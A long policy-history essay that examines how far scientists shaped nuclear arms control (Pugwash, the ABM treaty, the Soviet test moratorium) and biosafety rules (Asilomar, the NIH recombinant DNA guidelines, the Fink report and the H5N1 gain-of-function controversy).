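Public fear of radioactive fallout explains the terms of the 1963 treaty better than Pugwash does. In March 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo exploded in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT and dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) estimates that by the end of 1962 governments had set off explosions equivalent to more than 500 million tons of TNT. A survey in St Louis that tested children's milk teeth for radioactive strontium especially alarmed Americans. Von Hippel calls the treaty an environmental measure rather than an arms control one, and the description fits because the treaty stopped the three countries from adding to the fallout but let them go on developing weapons.

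Scientists helped cause the alarm. The American chemist Linus Pauling and the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov both estimated that radioactive carbon from the tests would cause millions of cancers and genetic defects. Pauling campaigned in public and picketed the White House. Sakharov was much better placed to warn his government, and he appealed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for fewer large explosions, but Khrushchev ignored him.

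Pugwash also contributed to this pressure. Kraft and colleagues describe it as an important early forum where scientists shared data on radiation and health. But the alarm had begun with the Bravo test, three years before the first conference, and would have continued without Pugwash.

The other main rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a reason to show that they could agree on something. The crisis came between the London conference and the Soviet offer of black boxes, so it may have contributed to the offer. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had another unofficial channel. Kraft and Sachse cite research by Allen Pietrobon on Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders from October 1962 to August 1963. Cousins could speak to both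 of them directly, whereas an idea from Pugwash had to pass through several people to reach either.

The three governments would probably have signed a similar treaty without Pugwash. In August 1962, a few days before the London conference opened, the United States and Britain had already proposed a ban that left out underground tests.

### Why missile defences could make war more likely

The 1972 treaty dealt with anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s, American strategists and scientists came to think ABMs were dangerous, even though they seem to protect people and threaten nobody.

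Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and each knows that a surprise attack would destroy four-fifths of its force. The 200 surviving missiles are enough to devastate the attacker, so neither side attacks. Then one country builds a defence that can stop 200 missiles. This would hardly help if its rival struck first, because 800 of the 1,000 would still get through. But if the country with the defence struck first, it could stop all 200 missiles fired in reply. In a crisis it might be tempted to attack, and its rival, knowing this, might be tempted to attack even sooner.

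The rival can also respond by building more missiles. To get 100 past the defence after a surprise attack, it needs 300 to survive, which requires a force of 1,500. The first country may then add interceptors, continuing a race in which both spend a great deal without becoming safer.

The Soviet Union began deploying missile interceptors around Moscow in 1962 and 1963 and eventually built 64. Von Hippel writes that the United States responded by developing missiles with several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

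### How American scientists made the case to Soviet colleagues

The Americans brought this argument to Pugwash in January 1964. It was unfamiliar to most of the Soviet delegates, whose armed forces still planned to strike first if war seemed certain. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of mutual assured destruction, in which each side stays safe by leaving itself open to retaliation. The Americans had to work hard to persuade them.

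The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* is the main study of Pugwash's effect on Soviet policy, traced one change of mind. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings. This account rests largely on the memories of two Americans who spoke to him before and after.

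The smaller meetings may have mattered more than the conferences. A Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which grew out of Pugwash, met from 1961 to 1975 under the chemist Paul Doty and the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov. Soviet scientists could also read the case against ABMs in American journals, but those articles discussed American interests. At the meetings, someone they had known for years could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, listen to their objections, and try again a few months later. Some Soviet experts who never went to Pugwash turned against ABMs anyway, so the argument could also have spread without the meetings.

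### What changed between Kosygin's refusal and the treaty

By mid-1967, three years of discussion among scientists had not changed the Soviet government's position. In February the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London that a system for warding off attack saved lives and did not cause an arms race. In June he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued directly to him for limits on such systems but did not persuade him.

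In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and in 1974 the two governments cut this to one each. By then Soviet officials were themselves saying that missile defences could be destabilising.

Pugwash scientists had opportunities to bring about this change. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. Several participants knew members of the small circle that decided arms control policy, which included Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev. But there is hardly any record of a scientist making the case for limits to anyone in that circle.

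Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an agreement with the United States, and their own ABM projects had gone badly. If they had already concluded that the interceptors would never work, they gave up nothing of value and did not need scientists to convince them that defences were dangerous. Evangelista thinks that some of them still had hopes for the technology, in which case the argument about stability could have persuaded them to sign. The surviving evidence does not settle which is right. Scientists were also not the only people making the argument, since Kosygin had heard it from McNamara. Soviet negotiators who repeated it may have believed it, or they may have been using terms that Americans would find reassuring.

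The American decision owed little to persuasion at Pugwash. Johnson had approved a national missile defence system in 1967, and the army planned to put its nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Residents objected. Von Hippel argues that Congress only then began to listen to scientists who said the system would be easy to defeat, and that President Nixon traded it away in 1972 for limits on the Soviet one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a study of the Nixon administration's negotiations, argues that the administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and American advantage all at once.

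Only a quite narrow claim for Pugwash is therefore plausible. It helped Soviet scientists understand and accept an American argument, which may have made their government readier to agree to strict limits. Von Hippel goes further and states that the scientists convinced their leaders. There is good evidence that the scientists changed their own minds, but their effect on the leaders is inferred from access and timing.

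The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, together with an agreement on offensive missiles signed at the same time, made later negotiations easier, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But it did not end the arms race, and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

### What reviews and Soviet archives can establish

The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the literature on Pugwash for the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the work, thought the review made a fairly strong case that the conferences had pushed international politics towards cooperation, and singled out the treaties of 1963 and 1972. For both treaties, the review cites people closely involved in the negotiations who gave Pugwash credit. They had less reason to flatter the conferences than the organisers did, but a negotiator can say that an idea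 was useful without knowing whether the talks would have succeeded anyway.

Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) also explains why Pugwash's effect on treaties is so hard to study. The meetings were private, the organisation was complicated, and it kept no institutional archive. Its leaders preferred to do sensitive business by telephone or in person, and the minutes of their committee are often little more than a list of topics. These habits made Pugwash attractive to governments but made its work harder to study.

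The organisers' own claims of influence need particular caution. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) declared that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired a Soviet proposal at the United Nations in 1962, under which each side would keep a minimum number of missiles while it disarmed. It pointed to the close match between ideas discussed at Pugwash and at the official talks in Geneva. But diplomats and scientists working on the same problem in the same years were likely to have similar ideas anyway.

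Evangelista had better material, from the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee. One of the most valuable documents he found was a report on fifteen years of Pugwash that Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972, four months after the ABM treaty. Millionshchikov was trying to justify further government support, so he had good reason to make the conferences sound important. But some of his readers knew how Soviet policy had been made, which limited how far he could exaggerate.

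Historians who have used other archives are cautious. Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had examined systematically, found that Pugwash was historically significant as a forum but had clear limits. Kraft and Sachse prefer to stop asking about influence in the narrow sense, and suggest that the conferences were useful because they lasted so long. Their long life probably is a sign of usefulness, but governments could have used the meetings to learn what the other side was thinking without changing any policy.

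### Did Soviet delegates simply serve the state?

American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, and a Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff analysis of it in 1961. The critics had some grounds for suspicion. The Soviet authorities hoped to use the meetings to promote their foreign policy, and they chose delegates they considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Soviet hard-liners, however, complained that Pugwash served Western imperialism.

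The Western organisers knew about these controls and accepted them. A Soviet scientist with no ties to his government could have spoken freely but could not have carried an idea to the Kremlin. Kraft and Sachse argue that the Soviet delegates' closeness to power was useful because it gave Western participants a view of Soviet thinking and a possible route to Soviet leaders. The Americans were not wholly independent either. Evangelista and colleagues point out that some kept in close touch with the White House, partly to show Soviet colleagues that they were worth talking to. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an official advisory board to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

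The history of the ABM treaty is also evidence against the critics' fear that Soviet delegates would win naive Americans over to Moscow's policies. On missile defence, an American idea spread to the Soviet Union and Soviet policy changed.

The criticism still makes influence hard to measure. When a delegate who took instructions began to agree with the Americans, they may have persuaded him, or his instructions may have changed. But the public disagreement between Soviet delegates in 1967 suggests that they had no single line to follow on missile defence.

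### Velikhov, Gorbachev and the test moratorium

Evangelista uses what he calls the "paradox of state strength" to explain why scientists could sometimes achieve more in Moscow than in Washington. A highly centralised state lets few people near its leaders and punishes open dissent. But once someone has persuaded the leader, the government can act quickly because nobody else can block the decision. In a democracy such as the United States, scientists can get a hearing much more easily, but so can their opponents.

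Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who had attended Pugwash conferences, had access to the Soviet government as a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1983, after President Reagan announced a plan for missile defences in space, Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they had given up their opposition to such systems. Twenty years earlier, American scientists had tried to persuade Soviet scientists to oppose them. The letter suited the Soviet government, which opposed Reagan's plan. Velikhov then organised a committee of Soviet scientists to work with American ones. In its studies, the committee advised the Soviet Union to rely on cheaper countermeasures rather than build a similar system.

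In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising member of the Soviet leadership, on a visit to Britain. Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took over as Soviet leader in March 1985. On 6 August that year, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without waiting for the United States to do the same.

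Von Hippel and colleagues, who worked with Velikhov, describe the moratorium as Gorbachev's initiative rather than Velikhov's. Gorbachev had a precedent in Khrushchev's moratorium of 1958, and he regarded the antinuclear movements in the West as allies. But according to Open Philanthropy's summary of the Rubinson review, he told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. This is strong testimony because Gorbachev made the decision, though he was speaking to Rotblat, who had run Pugwash for years.

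Velikhov's part in checking the moratorium is much better documented. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, he proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, suggested joint seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July. The Soviet government had let a complete test ban fail in 1963 because it feared foreign inspectors, but it now admitted foreign scientists to the region around its main test site.

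These stations did what the black boxes of 1962 had been meant to do, but Pugwash did not organise them. The work went through the environmental group, the Federation of American Scientists and the Soviet Academy. Pugwash's influence was at most indirect, through the contacts and habits of cooperation it had built since 1957. Von Hippel and colleagues took part in many of these events, so their account may give scientists too large a role, although the main dates are easy to check.

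The American response was slower, as Evangelista's argument would predict. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union did the same. Supporters needed another six years to win over the Senate, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992. By then the Soviet moratorium was long over. Gorbachev had extended it through 1986, but Reagan never joined it. The power that let Gorbachev stop testing quickly also let him start again, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. The American law also required the government to begin negotiations on a complete ban, which led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty cannot take effect until nine more countries, including the United States, ratify it, but since 1998 only North Korea has broken its terms.

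## Why did the US government adopt the rules biologists proposed at Asilomar?

The biologists who worried about gene splicing in the 1970s mainly had to persuade one another, whereas scientists who wanted to limit nuclear weapons needed the consent of presidents, generals and a rival state. In July 1974 a group of the biologists called for a moratorium on some of their own experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to draw up safety rules. The NIH issued rules in June 1976.

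### Gene splicing and its feared hazards

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. A researcher takes out a plasmid and cuts it open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points, then uses the same enzyme to cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some enzymes leave "sticky" ends that attach to any other ends cut in the same way, so a few plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts these plasmids back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, put the added DNA at less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own.

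The worry was mostly about the bacterium researchers used, *Escherichia coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease, so an escaped gene might spread. It might make a harmless bacterium produce a toxin or resist antibiotics, or it might carry part of a tumour-causing virus.

Biologists first argued about the safety of recombinant DNA in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack as later calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted colleagues and voluntarily postponed the experiment.

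Laboratory habits added to the concern. Many molecular biologists had trained as chemists or geneticists and knew little about handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures up through glass tubes, with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

### Two letters and a moratorium

In June 1973, at a research conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the scientists still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government. In the letter, the conference's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked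 only for a committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines" if necessary. *Science* published the letter that September.

The academy asked Maxine Singer, who worked at the NIH, to suggest a committee leader, and she named Berg. He met six other scientists for a day in April 1974. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in July with eleven signatures. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. It urged caution with other animal DNA, called for an international meeting early the next year, and asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee. The signatories admitted they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated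 risk".

Philip Handler, the academy's president, did not want the letter to look like a private one, so the academy made Berg's group an official committee before publication. According to the journalist John Lear, whose account Fredrickson follows, Cohen discovered that the group included no plasmid experts and threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him and Boyer to sign, so the letter had the support of the two men whose work had prompted the alarm.

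Grace (2015) concludes in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that scientists everywhere seem to have observed the moratorium. They did so voluntarily in most places, but the French research agency enforced it through its grant reviews.

The NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974, less than three months after the Berg letter. The committee's founding document gave it three tasks: to evaluate the hazards, to develop ways of limiting the spread of the molecules, and to devise guidelines for researchers. Officials had copied these tasks almost word for word from the scientists' request in the Berg letter, which is strong evidence of *counterfactual influence*.

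### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 Americans and 60 scientists from twelve other countries attended. Berg had the final say over the invitations, and the NIH paid most of the cost. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

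The biologists at Asilomar disagreed almost at once. A panel on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions on many kinds of experiment. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, feared that the panel's proposals would become law. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked which panel members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and the members admitted that they had too little experience.

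The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued that researchers could break the deadlock by using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which would make an escape less dangerous. Some participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

On the third evening, several lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how injured workers or members of the public might sue, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen.

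The participants agreed less than the vote suggests. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording. Anderson later said he had voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues. Grace also reports a later claim, based on accounts by Cohen and Boyer, that some scientists had been afraid to speak their minds.

The NIH committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Ten of its twelve members had just been at Asilomar. One of them, Waclaw Szybalski, had voted against the statement.

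### How the rules matched precautions to experiments

*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed that the precautions for each experiment should match its estimated risk. The rules would start strict and change as scientists learned more. The precautions included *physical containment*, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and *biological containment*, which uses organisms that are unlikely to survive or spread if they escape. The conference defined four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

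| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking up liquids by mouth; laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves; transfers inside safety cabinets; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards; weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Air locks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested organisms that can grow only in the laboratory |

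Under the rules proposed at Asilomar, a researcher who wanted to copy random pieces of mouse DNA in *E. coli* would need a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria, because participants thought DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could harm people. Frog DNA would require only a low-risk laboratory and the safest available bacteria, unless the frog made something dangerous such as a toxin. If the researcher later purified a single mouse gene, knew what it did and could judge it non-toxic, the work could move to a low-risk laboratory with ordinary bacteria. Nobody was to copy toxin genes for the time being.

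Combining the two kinds of containment gives much more protection than either alone. If bacteria escaped in one experiment out of 1,000, and the weakened strain survived one escape in 1,000, bacteria would escape and survive in one experiment out of a million, as long as the two failures were unrelated.

The NIH guidelines of 1976 kept this system but specified it in more detail, defining four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses. EK2 required laboratory tests showing that a modified strain would very rarely preserve the added genes outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, reported that by January 1977 the NIH had certified only three EK2 combinations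 and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. The guidelines also prohibited releasing modified organisms into the environment.

### Why adoption was easy

Donald Fredrickson became NIH director in mid-1975, after the conference. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalled that he had barely heard of restriction enzymes then. The advisory committee was already drafting rules. Most of the letters about its July 1975 draft were complaints that it was too lax, and the committee agreed on a new version in December. Fredrickson then held a public hearing, which the law did not require and many scientists resented. He made some changes, mainly to how the rules would be administered, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

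The government accepted the biologists' approach but set somewhat stricter rules than they had proposed. The Congressional Research Service (1982) described the guidelines as a formal version of the Asilomar report, and the NIH (1976) stated in its press release that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under looser conditions.

The biologists were asking for rules on themselves, so there was no separate industry or profession to fight them. The NIH also didn't need a new law, because its director could already set conditions on grants. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, notes that researchers knew they could lose their funding if they broke the rules. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation in 1980, the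 NIH penalised him on his existing grants and limited his chances of getting new ones for three years.

The guidelines also required the government to give up very little. The NIH only had to delay some experiments, whereas Truman would have had to forgo the hydrogen bomb if he had followed his advisers' advice in 1949. Scientists bore most of the inconvenience. No rival state seemed likely to benefit from the delay, and the Soviet delegation at Asilomar supported the consensus. Berg's group had also told the NIH exactly what to do next.

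The NIH would probably have adopted some safety rules even without the biologists' letters. It had set up a biohazards committee for its own laboratories in 1972, and it later asked outside researchers to agree to precautions before it sent them certain hybrid viruses. But many of those researchers ignored the agreements, and nothing suggests that the NIH was planning national rules for gene splicing. The biologists' influence on the 1976 rules is therefore much clearer than Pugwash's influence on arms control treaties.

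### The Cambridge hearings

The NIH guidelines applied only to laboratories that NIH funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded, but private companies could still ignore them. Some people living near university laboratories also doubted that scientists should decide what was safe.

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on research at Harvard and MIT. The council called for a halt to experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of physical containment, and appointed a review board of local people. The members were a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer, a doctor, a social worker, a community worker and a professor of urban policy. According to Talbot, none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA.

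After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month. The board's seven members reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, although they started from the scientists' rules. Their work is evidence that the public could judge such a technical subject. Several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, also made the guidelines compulsory.

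### Why Congress did not pass a law

In July 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend the guidelines to all research, including private work. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that this would require a new law. Fredrickson counted 12 bills introduced in the Congress of 1977–78, and Talbot counted 16 in 1977 alone. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

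The scientists who had wanted NIH rules did not necessarily want a federal law. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including those setting out heavy penalties. Scientific organisations then appealed strongly to Congress, and Fredrickson recalled that legislators gradually lost enthusiasm for the legislation. He shared the scientists' dislike of inflexible laws, so he may have overstated the effect of their lobbying.

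Supporters of a law also disagreed with one another. Some wanted national rules that would override local ones, while others wanted towns to be able to set stricter standards. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the bills' failure to such divisions. Berg gave Grace another explanation, that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw its commercial prospects.

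New evidence also weakened the case for a law. In June 1977, while Congress was still considering the bills, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn *E. coli* K-12 into a dangerous germ. This removed one of the main fears behind the bills. The lobbying probably mattered, but the bills' supporters in Congress were also divided, and their strongest argument was getting weaker.

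### How the NIH relaxed the guidelines

The guidelines needed revision within six months, but the NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. A new version took effect only in January 1979, after public hearings and a long review by the health department. It exempted the experiments that seemed safest and relaxed the precautions for many others. It also gave the public a larger role. The advisory committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each institution's safety committee had to include at least two outsiders.

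After that, the NIH revised the rules about every three months. In 1980 it formally invited private companies to submit their work for review. Grace found that industry followed the guidelines more carefully than most universities did. Companies had more money for safety and good reasons to comply. By about 1982, according to Walters, the NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

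In 1980 and 1981, some of the Asilomar organisers were among those who proposed making the rules voluntary and abolishing the advisory committee they had asked for. Fredrickson relaxed the rules but kept the committee.

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed research by two or three years at most. No new epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, but this does not show that the rules prevented one, because the danger was probably very small and the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. The rules did improve laboratory safety in general, which was useful whether or not gene splicing was dangerous.

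### Were the wrong people in the room?

The organisers knew about the ethical questions but deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that participants at a smaller Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973 had discussed the social implications of genetic engineering. In 1975, one working group included a statement recommending a treaty against military uses, but the conference kept to laboratory safety. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that this restriction was essential to its success. They are probably right that 150 biologists could not have settled the ethics of altering human beings in four days, but their reply explains only why the conference was narrow, not whether anyone else was dealing with the questions they had set aside.

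The activist group Science for the People objected to the lack of public involvement. In an open letter to the conference, its members, several of them molecular biologists, wrote that scientists could not wisely regulate the field alone. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. Berg had invited one of its signatories, Jonathan Beckwith, who did not attend. Berg later argued that the journalists' presence had kept the conference from looking secretive, and that scientists had earned public trust by raising the dangers themselves. However, the journalists were there mainly to observe, and the hearings in Cambridge suggest that public trust was limited.

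Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, thought the organisers should have sought nominations from health organisations and contacted environmental and workplace-safety groups. He conceded that they might then have lost control of the discussion. The narrow guest list may have made the rules too strict as well as less democratic. Fredrickson wrote in 1979 that the guidelines had especially lacked advice from infection experts, who understood how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

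Critics, and some participants, have also argued that the conference served to prevent legislation. It was a case of *self-regulation*, in which a profession writes its own rules. The lawyers' session shows that fear of outside control affected the final day. Krimsky suspected that the organisers declined to publish a dissenting working group's views at length because visible disagreement might have encouraged others to take over. But before Congress had considered any bills, the Berg letter had asked a government agency to write guidelines, so the biologists cannot have been trying only to avoid government involvement. They seem to have wanted rules from an agency that already relied on scientists' judgement, and they opposed rules from legislators who might not.

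Berg and Baltimore doubt that the same method would work when the main disagreement is not scientific. An attempt to copy it for stem-cell research failed, apparently for that reason. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would now be harder to reach even on a scientific question, because research fields are larger and competition and commercial pressure are stronger. The NIH also lost some of its influence over researchers as private funding grew, because conditions on government grants covered a smaller share of the work than they had in 1976. Walters cites figures showing that US government spending on health research roughly doubled between 1986 and 1995, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry spending tripled from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion.

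## When did biologists' warnings about dangerous research lead to government rules?

The rules that the NIH adopted in 1976, after Asilomar, covered accidents in gene splicing but not deliberate misuse, because the conference had left biological weapons off its agenda. From 2001, biologists warned the US government that published research could help someone build a weapon, and that some experiments made viruses more dangerous than those found in nature. Over the next 25 years, the government created an advisory board, attached several sets of conditions to research money and finally stopped paying for some experiments. Like the 1976 rules, nearly all of these rules bind only people who take federal funds.

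### The Fink report and its advisory board

In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In 2002, an American team built poliovirus from chemicals. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey credit that experiment with showing that people could misuse gene synthesis (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Both research teams had done dual-use research, though neither meant any harm.

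The US National Academies asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how to prevent misuse of biotechnology research without damaging the research itself. The committee released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, in October 2003 and published the final edition in 2004. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that needed review before they began, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a microbe spread. The committee wanted the local safety committees that already checked gene-splicing experiments to review these too. It also asked the health department to create a national board of scientists and security specialists to advise on hard cases. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

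Some biologists feared any review for misuse would end in censorship. Other critics thought Fink's committee had asked for too little. John Steinbruner, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, wanted an international system of compulsory licences for the people and laboratories doing the most dangerous work.

In March 2004, five months after the report came out, the health department announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Fink's committee had proposed almost the same name, with "Biodefense" as the last word. The anthrax letters would probably have led to new rules anyway, and by the end of 2002 Congress had already restricted who could possess dangerous microbes. But those laws controlled samples. The board was to consider experiments and published results, and the idea of using such a board for this came from the scientists.

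The rest of their request was less successful. The board did not meet until mid-2005 and could only advise. The government did not tell local committees to review the seven kinds of experiment. In 2007 the board proposed a national review system with a revised list of seven worrying effects, but officials took almost five years to adopt such a system.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not pass easily between people. That year two groups with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was *gain-of-function research*, which gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. Both groups wanted to know whether H5N1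 could start a pandemic, and hoped their results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

The government asked the biosecurity board to examine both papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never asked for this before, and its members compared the moment to Asilomar. The journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

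Many flu researchers objected that countries with infected poultry needed the details to monitor the virus, and that too many people had already seen them for secrecy to work. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the halt until January 2013. The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 had also asked the NIH to write rules, but the flu researchers mainly wanted time to explain why their work was worth doing.

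In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people, many of them flu specialists, to Geneva. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish a revised paper, and by 12 votes to 6 to let Fouchier do the same. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The board had some good reasons to change its mind. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, so the virus looked less dangerous than early reports had suggested. Officials had also failed to find a lawful and workable way to share the details with selected scientists around the world. But Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who opposed the decision, complained to the NIH that officials had chosen the meeting's speakers to produce the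 result they wanted. The NIH denied this, but it had paid for both experiments and ran the board's office, so it was poorly placed to seek impartial advice.

The board's members failed to keep the details out of print, but the dispute led to the kind of rule they had proposed in 2007. On 29 March 2012, the day their meeting opened, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research. It required federal agencies to review the projects they funded on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins for seven effects, which officials had taken almost unchanged from the board's list. The similar wording is good evidence of the board's influence, but officials had left the proposal unused until a public row made it urgent, which suggests that advice alone had not been enough.

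Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two more documents on 21 February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their pause. One set conditions for funding H5N1 experiments like Fouchier's, and the other proposed that universities review dual-use work themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that US policies followed the scientists' self-imposed pause. This order of events doesn't show that the pause led to the policies, because the same controversy had prompted both.

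### Did the petition or the accidents bring about the pause of 2014?

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, thought these rules too weak. On 14 July 2014, he and 17 others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and founded the Cambridge Working Group. They asked for a halt to experiments that could create new pandemic viruses until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer ways of learning the same things. More than 300 people eventually signed their statement.

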